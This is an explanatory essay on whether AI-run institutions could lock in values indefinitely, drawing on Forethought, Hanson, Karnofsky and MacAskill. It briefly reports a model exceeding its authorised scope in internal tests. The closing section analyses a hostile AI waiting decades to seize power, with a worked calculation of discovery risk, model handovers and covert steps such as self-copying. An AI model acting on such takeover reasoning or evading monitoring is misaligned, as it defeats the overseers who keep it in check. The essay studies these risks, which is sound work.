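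Resets also create a weakness. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts that digital storage could preserve a ruler's values without error, but argues that anyone able to restart the ruling system could end its control. It suggests building in regular restarts as a safeguard. A restart could preserve a lock-in or break it, depending on who controls it and whether the system resumes power afterwards. Formation Research limits its proposal to roughly human-level systems and concedes that a system that can change its own design could remove the safeguard.

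### How confident the researchers are

Forethought rates the claims about storage and dominance as solid. It is less certain that AI systems would adopt an institution's values and keep them. The three researchers know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to.

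They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating. They also think a society could probably stay stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens, and that the arguments support giving this at least a 20% probability. These judgements don't cover whether anyone will build such an institution.

The claim about loyalty is the weakest of the three, and current evidence gives it little support. GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope even for the length of OpenAI's internal tests. But that was a commercial model built under competitive pressure, whereas Forethought imagines an institution with no rivals and plenty of time.

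The assumption of dominance matters even more for gaining power. In Forethought's scenario, the great powers create and arm the institution, so it never has to defeat them. The argument is about keeping power, and it gives no reason to think that an AI system could gain it. The three researchers also decline to discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after misaligned AI systems had taken over. An AI system might be able to use the same techniques to keep power, but only after seizing it.

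### Rot and rivals

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that immortality guarantees neither lasting values nor control of the world. He argued this in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, published on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, he wrote, yet their values often change greatly. Software is immortal too, but it "consistently rots". Immortality doesn't end competition either, since bacteria compete and biologists thought until recently that individual bacteria were immortal.

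Hanson uses "rot" to describe how a complex system becomes harder to change each time it adapts. When programmers add features to old software, parts that were once separate come to depend on one another, until it is easier to start again. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he sees the same pattern in brains, firms, empires and legal systems, and expects that people who imagine an eternal superintelligence have not considered it enough. In his writing about a future economy of emulated human brains, he guessed that each emulation would become fragile after a few centuries of experience and would have to be replaced by a copy of a fresh scan of a young person. This is very close to Forethought's remedy of resetting a worn system to an earlier state.

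The evidence that everything rots is mixed. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire pointed to Linux and Apache, two old and heavily modified programs that run much of the internet and have become more flexible over time. Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Why Does Software Rot?* that such programs last because their basic design suits a stable problem and never has to change. He also acknowledged that some generalist species have kept adapting for eons. In another post, *Will World Government Rot?*, he cited research showing that older firms grow more slowly but are no more likely to die.

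Rot differs from value drift, because a rigid institution might keep its original aims but lose the ability to achieve them when conditions change. Resets would only partly help, because a fresh copy of a mind, though as flexible as the original was, would have to work with laws, records and software that had grown more tangled over thousands of years.

Dominance is a better answer. An institution without rivals can survive being slow and rigid, and if it also stops technological change, it has less to adapt to. Hanson's account supports this, since most of the systems he exempts from software rot are small and simple, operate in stable environments, or have owners who spend enormous effort redesigning them. He has also written on Overcoming Bias that a world government would face no outside threats and so "could more easily preserve itself, even if harmful". *Beware Competent World Govt*,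 on the same blog, adds that a competent world government that aimed to preserve itself might be quite effective at preventing rivals.

Hanson and Forethought disagree more about whether a dominant institution is likely to arise than about what one could do. Hanson thinks MacAskill's version depends on a single AI system suddenly far outgrowing everyone else, which he considers unlikely.

In his Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky also treats competition as the main difficulty. He calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument that this may be the most important century in history. He lists aging and death, generational change, natural events and governments' limited control over their societies among the causes of change that technology could remove, and he thinks competition between societies is the cause most likely to remain. He suggests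 three ways it might end: the first developer of advanced AI could gain an overwhelming lead, the major powers could agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space could prove much easier to defend than to attack.

Karnofsky thinks the most ambitious and aggressive digital beings might populate most of the galaxy if competition does not end. That outcome might be predictable even though no ruler would have chosen it. An ageless AI system could survive in that world only by competing as hard as the others, which might require giving up some of its aims.

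Karnofsky also argues that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because an open society can close itself at any moment and may then never reopen. If the chance of closing were 0.1% a year, the chance of closing at some point in a thousand years would be 63%. The calculation assumes that a lock-in lasts once it begins, which is the point in dispute. He says he is far from confident in this part of his case.

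### A constitution that can answer questions

MacAskill has since described an AI-run institution in more practical terms in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. Political leaders would write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, give that AGI the power to do so, and store its weights in several places. As the enforcing systems learned and changed, the institution would reload the original to check that they still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and let them decide what the US Constitution means.

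The comparison also shows a difficulty, because the founders disagreed with each other and sometimes changed their minds. Madison opposed Hamilton's national bank as unconstitutional in 1791, but in 1816, as president, he signed the law that created another one. A court that consulted their ghosts would have got different answers depending on which man it asked and, for Madison, on when he was copied. The institution would have to choose one version as the original, and it could choose the wrong one even if it then preserved that version perfectly.

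MacAskill counts immortality as a separate way in which values might persist, but notes that they could be locked in without it. People might design each new generation of AI systems, and perhaps of children, to share their preferences, or alter their own minds so that their views could never change. He is not very confident that such things will happen, but considers them likely enough to be worth preparing for.

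### Could an AI system wait for decades?

Agelessness might also help an AI system gain power by letting it wait for the right moment. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy argues that a hostile AI could delay acting and spend decades earning trust, gathering resources and making people depend on it for energy, finance and health care, until resistance was almost impossible. Yampolskiy reasons that an AI that does not die might consider a delay of decades unimportant.

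How long an AI system can live does not settle whether waiting is a good plan. Suppose it would succeed with probability a if it acted now and with probability b if it acted after t years, and that it runs a constant yearly risk h of replacement or discovery in the meantime. Waiting is worthwhile only if

exp(−ht) × b > a.

Take a system with a 10% chance now and a 60% chance in ten years:

| Yearly risk of replacement or discovery | Chance of lasting ten years | Overall chance of success if it waits |
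|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 49% |
| 10% | 37% | 22% |
| 18% | 17% | 10% |
| 30% | 5% | 3% |

At a risk of about 18% a year, the system gains nothing by waiting, even though its position improves sixfold.

A model on its developer's servers would probably do badly on this test. If each model stayed in service for 16 months, the aim would have to survive seven handovers in ten years. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each handover, and the yearly risk of discovery was 10%, the aim would have an 18% chance of lasting the ten years undiscovered. The overall chance of success would be about 11%, hardly better than the chance from acting at once.

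People can also wait years for a chance to take power. Tokugawa Ieyasu served as an ally of Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the ruler of Japan, until Hideyoshi died in 1598. Within two years Ieyasu had beaten his main rivals in battle, and in 1603, at the age of 60, he became shogun, or military ruler. A healthy fifty-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 95% chance of living another ten years, so freedom from death raises the chance of success over a ten-year wait by only about 5%. It would make a large difference over fifty years, but a plan with a 10% yearly risk of discovery has less than a 1% chance of lasting that long. Freedom from death therefore makes a very long wait worthwhile only if the other risks are small.

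Ieyasu also benefited from facing a mortal ruler whose heir was a child. An AI system could outlive every official who might oppose it, but the companies and states they work for would replace them. Those organisations might also use the time to build better monitoring and newer models. In the main Forethought report, the three researchers expect AGI to speed up technological change and shifts in power so much that a single year could bring a great deal of turmoil. Karnofsky suggests that a lead of a few months in advanced AI could amount to several centuries of progress. If either forecast is right, a system that waited a decade might fall too far behind to catch up.

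Some of the preparations would raise the risk of discovery, because a system that secretly moved money, placed copies of itself on other computers or recruited allies would give people more chances to notice. A system that did nothing suspicious might stay hidden for a long time, but it would gain little except trust.

Yampolskiy's strongest point is about dependence. People are choosing to hand more and more work to AI systems, so an AI could gain influence without doing anything that looks hostile. But a hospital or power company that can't operate without AI may still be able to change suppliers. Growing dependence on AI would help a particular system only if its owners and customers could not replace it, or if its replacement shared its aims.
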